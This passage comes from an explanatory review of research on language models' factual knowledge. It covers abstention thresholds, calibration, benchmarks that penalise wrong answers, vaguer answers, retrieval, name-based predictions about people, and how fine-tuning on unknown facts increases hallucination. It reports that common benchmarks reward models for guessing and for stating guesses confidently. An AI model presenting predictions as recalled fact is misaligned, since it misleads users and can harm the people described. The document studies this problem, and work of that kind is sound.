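Builders of large knowledge bases have set much higher thresholds. Veseli and colleagues note that Yago, a well-known public knowledge base, is more than 95% accurate, and that Google never put its Knowledge Vault into production, partly because its accuracy fell short of 99%. Under the scoring rule, those thresholds correspond to penalties of 19 and 99 points. None of the seven relations in the BERT study reached 95%.

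### Confidence for each type of fact

The rule only works if the model's confidence is accurate. A model can be calibrated on average and still be badly wrong about particular types of fact.

Suppose a model has 80% confidence in every answer. Half of the questions are about native languages and half are about manufacturers, and it answers 95% of the first group and 65% of the second correctly. With a threshold of 75%, it answers everything and scores 0.20 points per question. If its confidence matched its accuracy on each relation, it would abstain on manufacturers and score 0.40.

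Measuring accuracy separately for each relation can help, but only if the test subjects resemble those people will ask about. For example, a confidence threshold for BERT's manufacturer predictions, set on products whose manufacturer was in Wikidata, did not carry over to products whose manufacturer was missing.

Accepting or rejecting whole relations, as Lu and colleagues' first suggestion implies, can also be too crude. In the invented example of registration authorities, the best guess was right for 95% of companies with a region in their names and 5% of the rest, or 68% overall. With a threshold of 75%, the average score across all companies would be −0.28 if the model answered for every company, zero if it rejected the relation, and +0.56 if it answered only for the 70% of companies with a region in their names.

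The model can choose the right companies only if its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This property is called *discrimination*, and calibration does not guarantee it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that has 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

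A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a model gives higher confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Yona and colleagues collected published values for factual questions and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85.

They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. It would then answer only about 38 of every 100 questions. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28% of its right answers, and the loss fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. A real model's losses could differ from these simulated ones.

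### How often models abstain

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the guessing on how developers test their models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but under its marking guide an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair answer that contains a false statement. When a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

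"Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests stating the confidence threshold for answering in each question of existing benchmarks. One could then test a model at several thresholds and check whether it abstains more often as the penalty for wrong answers rises. The paper argues that a separate benchmark for hallucinations would help less, because most of the scores that developers compete on would still reward guessing.

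*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that does penalise wrong answers. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 subjects, including law, medicine and business. Models answer without searching and are told that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering a question raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

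Only three of the 36 models scored above zero in November 2025, so a program that always said "I don't know" would have come fourth. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, got 36% of the questions right and scored 4.8. GPT-5 at its high setting got 39% right, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, which is about half of all the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right, but it gave wrong answers to just 26% of the rest. By these figures, it would have scored higher than GPT-5.

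These scores date from late 2025, and developers have released newer models since. The scores are also weak evidence about predictable relations, because Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert could answer, many of them about exact names, numbers and dates, for which the wording offers few cues. A model that rightly abstains on such questions might still be overconfident about the nationality of someone with a familiar-sounding name.

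The benchmark gives no credit for approximate answers either. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per ton. An answer of "25" counts as partially correct and earns the same score as "I don't know".

### Less specific answers

In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) argue that when a model must give either an exact answer or none, much of the information it has goes unused. They asked ChatGPT several times when the economist Mark Bils was born. It gave three different dates, in March, May and August, but all were in 1958, the correct year.

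One benchmark uses about 12,000 questions about people, places and works, with less specific correct answers added to each by a language model. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the accepted answers are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. A model's answer counts as accurate if it matches any of them, and a second score gives more credit for more specific answers.

They also tested DRAG, a method that samples several answers from a model and then has a model state what the answers have in common. The table shows approximate results for PaLM 2-M, a Google model of the time.

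| Method | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right but less specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 50% | – | 5% |
| Instruction to abstain when unsure | 35–37% | 20% | 5% |
| DRAG | 35–37% | 7% | 20% |

DRAG reduced errors about as much as abstention did, and replaced many of the refusals with answers that were vaguer but correct.

With the larger PaLM 2-L, the share of exact answers that were right fell steeply for obscure subjects. When less specific answers also counted, accuracy with DRAG levelled off. Yona and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of rare subjects, but in less detail. They acknowledge that guessing could contribute, because a model could answer "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name, while the city is much harder to guess.

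Later work has turned the idea into more general methods. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, treat a vague answer as a set of possible exact answers, and control how vague it is to give a statistical guarantee of accuracy. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, apply the idea to long texts. Their system splits a text into single claims, prompts the model for its confidence in each, and replaces every doubtful claim with the most specific version that passes a confidence threshold. Across five models and two benchmarks, this gave a better balance between errors and lost information than deleting the doubtful claims. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) studies the same kind of editing for AI agents.

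How specific an answer should be also follows from a scoring rule. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, give a right answer more credit the more it narrows down the possibilities. For dates, their formula is:

credit = log(1,000 ÷ remaining years) ÷ log(1,000 ÷ length of one day in years)

A correct full date earns 1 point, a correct year about 0.54 and a correct century about 0.18. A wrong answer loses 1 point, however vague it is. Suppose a model is 95% sure of someone's birth year. Giving only the year has an expected score of 0.95 × 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.46. Giving the full date is better only if the model is more than 73% sure of it.

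Ellinger and Groh fine-tuned four open models to choose the level of detail themselves. For each question about a famous person's birth or death, they sampled 20 answers from the model and looked for the most specific value on which at least 16 agreed. They trained the model to give that value, or to say "I don't know" if the answers disagreed too much. They also trained on questions with less specific answers from the 2024 dataset, to encourage the models to do the same for other types of fact.

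The table shows the average score per question on dates for people outside the training set. For the middle column, the researchers shortened the original model's answers to the year, or to the century for the smallest model. They chose that level of precision after seeing the test results, which gives this method an advantage.

| Model | Original | Cut to one level | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
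| LFM2.5-1.2B | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.24 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Always leaving out the day and month greatly improved results for three of the models. This comes closest to testing Lu and colleagues' second suggestion, although many of these dates are probably partly remembered rather than predicted. Fine-tuning did clearly better than always leaving out the day and month for two models, but worse for the largest.

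Gemma also had trouble with question types missing from the training data. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 36%, but judges who preferred "I don't know" to a wrong answer would have chosen the original model's responses far more often. In 916 of the 1,103 cases where the original was better, the fine-tuned model had replaced an abstention with a wrong answer. Ellinger and Groh suspect that their requirement of 16 matching answers out of 20 encouraged the model to answer too often, but they did not retrain it with a stricter requirement.

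Agreement between samples is also a poor safeguard against mistaken predictions. If a name strongly suggests the wrong country, all 20 answers may name that country, and the training would then reinforce the error.

### Memorising facts or looking them up

A model that had memorised every fact would not need to predict any. Lu and colleagues estimated that memorising Wikidata's roughly 15 billion facts would take a model with 1,000 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens into numbers, trained for 100 passes through the data. They extrapolated this from small models trained on samples of Wikidata, where the number of facts a model could memorise grew in proportion to its size.

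This is a very long extrapolation, since the largest model tested had only 308 million parameters of this kind, less than 1/3,000 as many. The 100 passes may be a bigger obstacle than the size, because ordinary pretraining usually makes about one. Wikidata also contains only some of the world's public facts.

Training a model on new facts can also erase old ones. When Lu and colleagues trained a small model on companies' longitudes and then on books' authors, its memorisation rate for longitudes fell from 20.9% to zero. Keeping a model up to date would therefore mean training it again on old facts along with the new ones.

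They recommend retrieval instead, in which software searches a source and puts the relevant passages in the model's prompt. They base this recommendation on the resources that memorisation takes, and did not test the recommendation. The argument is strongest for arbitrary facts such as a company's registration number, which software can find in a company register.

Retrieval helps less when no source states the fact. A model that finds the Wikipedia article on the football player Marcus Adams still has to infer his native language. The article may improve that inference, though, because an article can contain evidence of where someone grew up, which is usually a stronger cue than a name.

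Search does not stop models from guessing either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. Yona and colleagues (2026) add that a model with a search tool must judge when its own answer is good enough and what to do when a source contradicts it. Both judgements depend on discrimination, the model's ability to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. If it is confident in a wrong prediction, for example, it may never run the search that would correct it.

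Prediction can also make looking things up cheaper. Veseli and colleagues cite an estimate that adding a fact to a knowledge base by hand costs $2. They estimate that this would fall to $0.40 if a person only had to check a model's suggestion, which took about two minutes in their study. A wrong suggestion then wastes some of the checker's time but doesn't enter the database, so it makes sense to accept much less certain predictions.

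### Predictions about people

Wikidata generally discourages statistical inference. Automated programs edit it all the time, but Veseli and colleagues explain that these programs typically do tasks that people have defined in detail, such as copying statements from other structured sources.

BERT's confidence was high enough to supply native languages for about 6.8 million people who had none listed in Wikidata. At 82% accuracy, around 1.2 million of those statements would be wrong or lack support. If the predictions were added to the database, users could not tell them from statements with a source, and developers might train later models on them.

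The errors would fall repeatedly on people whose names don't match their nationality, language or religion, such as many descendants of migrants. Suppose 90 of 100 people with a certain kind of name are Indian citizens and ten are Kenyan. With a threshold of 75%, the best-scoring policy is to answer "Indian" every time, which earns an average of 0.60 points. The model would then be wrong about all ten Kenyans, and asking again wouldn't help them because their names stay the same.

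An average score does not show whom errors harm. The person who asks the question benefits from a usually correct answer, but an error may harm the person it describes. A higher penalty for errors would help with sensitive relations such as religion, where a prediction from a name can just repeat a stereotype. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm, but consider this impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the use. Someone who builds a particular product is in a better position to set the penalty.

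Ellinger and Groh warn that models may also give vaguer answers, or none, more often when asked about people and places that are poorly represented in their training data.

Mehri and Schütze think it may be misguided to assume, as is common, that a model should state only what its training text contains, along with paraphrases and logical consequences of that text. Models are useful partly because they make inferences that are not certain to be true. In their example, Mary grew up and went to school in France. Almost any reader would infer that her native language is French, and a model that refused to say so would be withholding that conclusion.

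This is a good reply to a ban on all inference, but a weaker defence of predictions from names. Several independent details of Mary's life support the conclusion about her, whereas a name is a single cue that she could have got from a grandparent or a spouse. The reply also addresses only whether a model should draw such conclusions, not whether it should present them in the same way as facts it has read.

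### Labelling an answer as an inference

A model could say "Mary's native language is French", or it could say "Mary's native language is probably French, since she grew up and went to school in France". If her parents raised her in Portuguese, the first answer is false, but the second is still a reasonable summary of the evidence and lets a reader see what to check.

Yona and colleagues make a similar proposal in their 2026 paper. They define a hallucination as an error that a model states with confidence, so a wrong answer with a suitable warning doesn't count. Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of a group of answers and is right about 60% of them. It would have to withhold the whole group to avoid errors, but if it can express doubt, it can give all the answers and let the reader decide how much to rely on them.

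One proposed standard is that a model's wording should match its *intrinsic* uncertainty, meaning how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. A model could in principle meet this standard even if it can't distinguish its true answers from its false ones. However, the standard isn't enough for predictions from names. If a model says every time that a Kenyan person is Indian, its answers are consistent, so the standard would let it state the error without any warning.

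A label that names the evidence would cover this case. If the model writes "Probably Indian, judging by the name", the reader learns that it has no record of the person's citizenship, however sure it is. Yona and colleagues similarly want models to identify why they are uncertain and choose their words accordingly.

Labelling predictions is difficult because the model has to distinguish them from facts it recalls. Even the classifier that Saynova and colleagues trained to separate recall from guessing was wrong in about a quarter of cases. Labels with a similar error rate would often present guesses as recalled facts and mark facts from the training data as guesses. Searching for a source would be more reliable. If the search finds a statement of the fact, the model can cite it, and if not, it can label the answer as a prediction.

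Labels can also get lost. Jiang and colleagues observe that hedged answers are hard to use in later processing. A program that copies "French" into a table may drop the word "probably", so a database would need a separate field to record that a value is an inference. Readers may also ignore labels, particularly if a model attaches one to every answer.

If readers take notice of labels, labelling changes which predictions are worth giving. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, and a wrong answer loses 3 points when stated as fact but only 1 when clearly labelled as an inference, because the reader is more likely to check it. The threshold for answering then falls from 75% to 50%. BERT's predictions of software developers, which are 62% accurate, would lose an average of 0.52 points each as plain statements but gain 0.24 as labelled inferences. Its predictions of manufacturers, which are 22%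 accurate, would still be worse than not answering.

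## Does fine-tuning on some facts improve answers about others?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the native languages of 500 people, and the model then gives more correct answers about 500 other people. Fine-tuning may have taught it which names go with which languages, so it can predict a person's language from their name without having learned that fact. Or the model may have stored the other people's languages during pretraining, and fine-tuning taught it to give them when asked this kind of question. Bringing out stored facts in this way is called *elicitation*.

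The test facts are missing from the fine-tuning data, so prediction and elicitation both raise generalisation accuracy. But if a fact was missing from all of the model's training, the model can only get it right by prediction.

Most of the reported gains come from elicitation, meaning that fine-tuning helps models produce facts they had already stored. The clearest exceptions are the company study, whose models mostly started from random weights, and Mehri and Schütze's animal labels, which no model could have stored. Zhong and colleagues also used controls and found that much of the benefit of tuned prompts came from predicting answers rather than recalling them.

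### Biographies of invented people

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li ran the best-known experiment on elicitation, in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. They trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on biographies of all these people, fine-tuned it on questions about half of them, and tested it on the same questions about the other half.

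The first five attributes are random and independent, so a person's name gives no clue to them. The sixth, the city of work, is always the location of the employer's headquarters. Because 13.7% of the companies have their headquarters in New York, always answering "New York" would be right about that often. Across all six attributes, always giving the most common answer would score only about 3%.

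| Biographies in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One per person, with the facts always in the same order | 9.7% |
| Five per person, in different wordings but the same order | 41% |
| Five per person, in the same wording but different orders | 70% |
| Five per person, in different wordings and orders | 96.6% |

The model in the first row could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly and learned the answers to its fine-tuning questions, but it could not answer most questions about people those questions didn't cover. Neither a larger model nor longer training helped. For these people, its accuracy was 33% on birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the biographies, and much lower on most other attributes.

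The 96.6% in the last row is far higher than guessing would give, so nearly all of those answers must have come from the biographies. Fine-tuning on half of the people taught the model to answer questions about the other half from what it had stored about them.

Linear probes suggest why varied biographies matter. When the model was trained on one biography per person, a probe applied just after the name could hardly predict the employer. The model had linked the employer to the details that came before it in the biography, and a question does not include those details. With five varied biographies per person, the same probe was almost always right, so the model had linked the employer directly to the name.

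The city of work was the hardest attribute to extract, even though it was the only one the model could infer from another. In one version with five wordings in a fixed order, a probe applied after the name predicted the employer correctly 98.1% of the time but the city only 58.8%. The model tended to link the city to the employer instead of the person, so answering from the name alone meant first recalling the employer and then its city.

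Training on several biographies of some people can also improve a model's answers about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each to the training data, then fine-tuned the model only on questions about these added people. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. When they instead mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, accuracy for the other half was 86.6% with one biography per person.

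### Facts held out of one stage of training

A fact can be held out of one stage of training but not another. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025), models first memorised invented pairs of names joined by a meaningless symbol, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". The researchers then fine-tuned the models to answer a real question about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", and asked the same question about the others.

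The main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned the meaning of the symbol quickly. For facts about authors, it needed only one example to answer every question in the trained wording. The model had already memorised all of the held-out facts in the first stage, although Wu and colleagues call this result generalisation to those facts. When they cut that stage short, so that the model could reproduce only 48% of the pairs, its accuracy after fine-tuning on half of them was 38%.

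*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* found the same effect for five types of fact. One version of a model first trained on a set of facts written only as plain statements, while another trained on the same facts written in five different forms. Both versions then learned the same new facts as plain statements. The table shows how often each could give the new facts in a list format.

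| Relation | Earlier training on statements only | Earlier training on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.2% | 97.0% |
| Currency | 0.4% | 98.9% |
| Population | 3.8% | 99.1% |
| Founder | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| Birth year | 34.4% | 98.2% |

Both versions had learned at least 98% of the new facts in the original wording, so the differences in the table come from how well they could retrieve those facts. These differences also have little to do with how predictable each relation is, since a founder is normally much harder to guess than a currency.

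Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) trained models on rare facts and tested them on common facts from other relations. The models could then give answers they could not give before. Because the relations differed, the training could not have taught the models which answers are likely for the tested ones.

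### Sorting facts into known and unknown

Researchers have to estimate which facts a model pretrained on web text has stored. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this for Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of four example questions. For each set, they took the model's top answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question.

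They called a fact unknown if all 170 of the model's answers were wrong. They divided known facts by whether the model's top answer was always right, sometimes right, or never right although at least one sampled answer was. They then fine-tuned the model on 6,142 facts from one group at a time and tested it on held-out facts from the same 12 relations.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test facts, best stopping point | All test facts, after 50 passes | Test facts always right before, after 50 passes | Unknown test facts, after 50 passes |
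|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% | 0.7% |
| Top answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| Only a sample right | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% | 2.2% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% | 3.2% |

Training on facts that the model sometimes got right was the most useful. It improved the model's answers about other facts it sometimes got right, without harming its answers about the facts it knew best.

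Training on unknown facts barely improved answers about other unknown facts. After 50 passes, the model got 3.2% of them right, compared with 0.7% after training on the best-known facts, a gain of about 87 correct answers. It gave about 1,050 fewer correct answers about the test facts it had always got right before.

This does not mean that unseen facts are generally unpredictable, because the sorting removed most predictable facts from the unknown group. If PaLM 2-S could guess an answer from a name, at least one of its 170 attempts was likely to be right, and the fact counted as known. The share of unknown facts also varied widely between relations.

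| Relation | Unknown | Top answer always right |
|---|---|---|
| Country where a place is located | 5% | 45% |
| Language of a written work | 7% | 59% |
| Capital | 10% | 66% |
| Manufacturer | 23% | 30% |
| Place of birth | 50% | 11% |
| Record label | 51% | 5% |
| Performer of a work | 68% | 10% |

Capitals are hard to guess, so the model must have stored most of those it got right. But many of its correct answers about countries and languages could be guesses. A gain on "known" facts can therefore come from both eliciting stored facts and guessing better, and Gekhman and colleagues did not separate the two.

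### What happens as a model learns unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues also varied the share of unknown facts in the training data. They found that a simple formula described the model's test accuracy well, in percentage points:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts. For example, if half of the training facts are unknown, learning all of the unknown ones lowers the score by about four points.

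The harm also extended to seven relations that were absent from the fine-tuning data and chosen to be unlike those in it. Learning where unfamiliar places are could therefore make the model worse at naming the founders of organisations. The formula for these seven relations was 36.2 + 3.2K − 3.0U, so the effect was less than half as large as for the trained relations.

PaLM 2-S learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its test accuracy was usually highest after five to ten passes through the training data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference to accuracy at that point, but including them lowered accuracy substantially if training continued.

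Another remedy was to keep the unknown questions but replace their answers with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, the model trained on the original answers responded to every test question and got 43.0% right at its best stopping point. The model trained on the replaced answers responded to 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all test questions, correct answers fell from 43% to 36% and wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%.

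Gekhman and colleagues tested a single model, but others have found similar effects. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (Yuan, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reported a month earlier that fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on known facts worked better than fine-tuning it on unknown facts or a mixture of the two.

### Why new facts change old answers

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not. Its accuracy on held-out facts that it had known well rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. There was no such fall when they left out the unknown facts.

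They then taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names made from parts of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes such as Loc_fcfb46ee. After a million new facts, accuracy on known facts dropped by 39 points with the realistic names but by no more than four with the codes. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the difference.

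The damage also grew with the degree of resemblance. With 10,000 new facts, it was 2.1 points for the codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for two mixtures of name and code, and 10.3 for the realistic names.

The researchers explain this with a simplified model of memory. Suppose one training step teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece. The effect on its answer for Milan is roughly:

change in the score of "Greece" for Milan = strength of the update towards "Greece" × similarity of Bergadena and Milan

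If the model's internal representations of the two names are very similar, "Greece" may eventually overtake "Italy" as the answer for Milan. The answer for Milan is hardly affected when the similarity is close to zero, as it is for a random code.

Something similar probably helps models predict unseen facts when similar names indicate similar answers, as with the Zhangjiajie longitudes. In the experiment with invented places, a name like Bergadena was a poor guide to its assigned country, so what carried over to real places was mostly wrong. Kaplan and colleagues did not test names that indicate the country. We would expect less harm from those, and perhaps some benefit.

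### Effects on other types of fact

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined how the harm spreads between types of fact. They invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They trained their models on some of these people in advance, so they knew exactly which facts the models had stored.

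When all the fine-tuning facts of one type were unknown, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Accuracy on the other three types fell much less, probably because the training data still contained known facts of those types. Answers to real questions from Wikidata also got worse. These results are averages over the four types, so they do not show whether accuracy fell more for universities, for example, than for birth years.

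The mix of known and unknown facts within each type also mattered. A few unknown facts did little harm if the rest of the type was known, but did severe damage if the researchers removed the known facts of that type.

In a separate test with reasoning questions, the harm spread mainly to tasks with similar wording. Training on unknown facts reduced accuracy by 26% on the same task, 17% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and 7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. Dang and colleagues found that the models were paying less attention to the person's name and more to the rest of the question, which may help to explain why training on one relation can harm another.

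### Are the old facts lost?

A model can retain a fact even when it answers a question about it wrongly after fine-tuning. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning reduced a model's accuracy on a set of trivia questions from 63.1% to 43.8%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice versions hardly changed, so it could still pick out many of the answers that it no longer produced.

Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, tested how much a better prompt could undo the damage from fine-tuning on unknown facts. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on known facts and another on unknown facts, then tested each copy with and without worked examples in the prompt. Some of the examples included written reasoning. The table shows accuracy at the best stopping point.

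| Questions | Prompt | Trained on known facts | Trained on unknown facts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | Question only | 40.3% | 28.3% | 12.1 points |
| EntityQuestions | With examples | 43.5% | 41.6% | 1.9 points |
| PopQA | Question only | 36.8% | 31.3% | 5.5 points |
| PopQA | With examples | 38.8% | 39.8% | −1.1 points |
| MMLU | Question only | 37.5% | 34.9% | 2.6 points |
| MMLU | With examples | 67.6% | 54.8% | 12.8 points |

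Adding examples to the prompt removed most or all of the gap on the Wikidata questions in EntityQuestions and PopQA. The examples were about other subjects and could not supply the answers, so the model must still have had the information it needed. Some of that information may have been general knowledge that helped it guess.

The gap widened on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and hardly changed for written biographies. The comparison also favours the model trained on unknown facts, because Gong and colleagues tried three sets of examples and reported the one that worked best for that model. Good prompts can therefore hide damage from fine-tuning, so a developer whose users ask plain questions should test with plain questions.

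### Choosing training facts and test questions

The best training facts for elicitation are those the model already gets right some of the time. It also helps if pretraining included each fact in several wordings, because fine-tuning can't easily bring out a fact the model has not linked to its subject.

Training on unknown facts is riskier, particularly when training continues until the model has learned them all, their subjects have names similar to those of familiar subjects, and the data contains no known facts of the same type. But a developer who wants a model to learn a new regularity, such as which suppliers belong in which risk group, has to train it on unknown facts.

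Two methods can limit the damage in that case. Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from the answer probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the drop in performance on known facts from about 15 points to two, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Dang and colleagues saved some known facts for the end of training. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts.

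A developer who only wants the model to learn a question format can instead update just the attention layers, which control how the model combines information from different words. When Kaplan and colleagues tested this, the model learned only 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93.1% accuracy on held-out known ones.

A single average over held-out questions can't show which of these effects has occurred. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% on 500 known facts and rises from 10% to 25% on 500 facts that the model could not have stored. The average stays at 52.5%, although the model has become better at predicting and worse at recalling. A test set should therefore contain separate groups of questions:

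| Held-out questions | What they measure |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary facts that the pretraining text states, such as authors' birth dates | Elicitation, since the model can hardly guess the answers |
| Predictable facts about subjects newer than the pretraining text, such as where recently founded companies are registered | Prediction, since the model cannot have stored the answers |
| Facts that the model reliably answered before fine-tuning | Damage to existing answers |
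| Known facts from relations left out of fine-tuning, with similar and different wording | How far the damage spreads |

The second group needs a further control, because fine-tuning may only teach the model to answer in the right format. A developer could fine-tune another copy on a different relation with the same format. If only the copy trained on company registrations improves on companies outside its fine-tuning data, and it also does better than always giving the most common answer, it has probably learned something about which companies register where.

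When no subjects are new enough, researchers can remove existing ones from the training text. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) trained models further on Persian text with and without the sentences that named the test subjects. For places of death, accuracy was near or below the floor in both cases. The models had not learned these facts even from the full text, so the comparison could not show whether they relied on memory or prediction. Such a test is informative only for relations that a model can learn from the full text.
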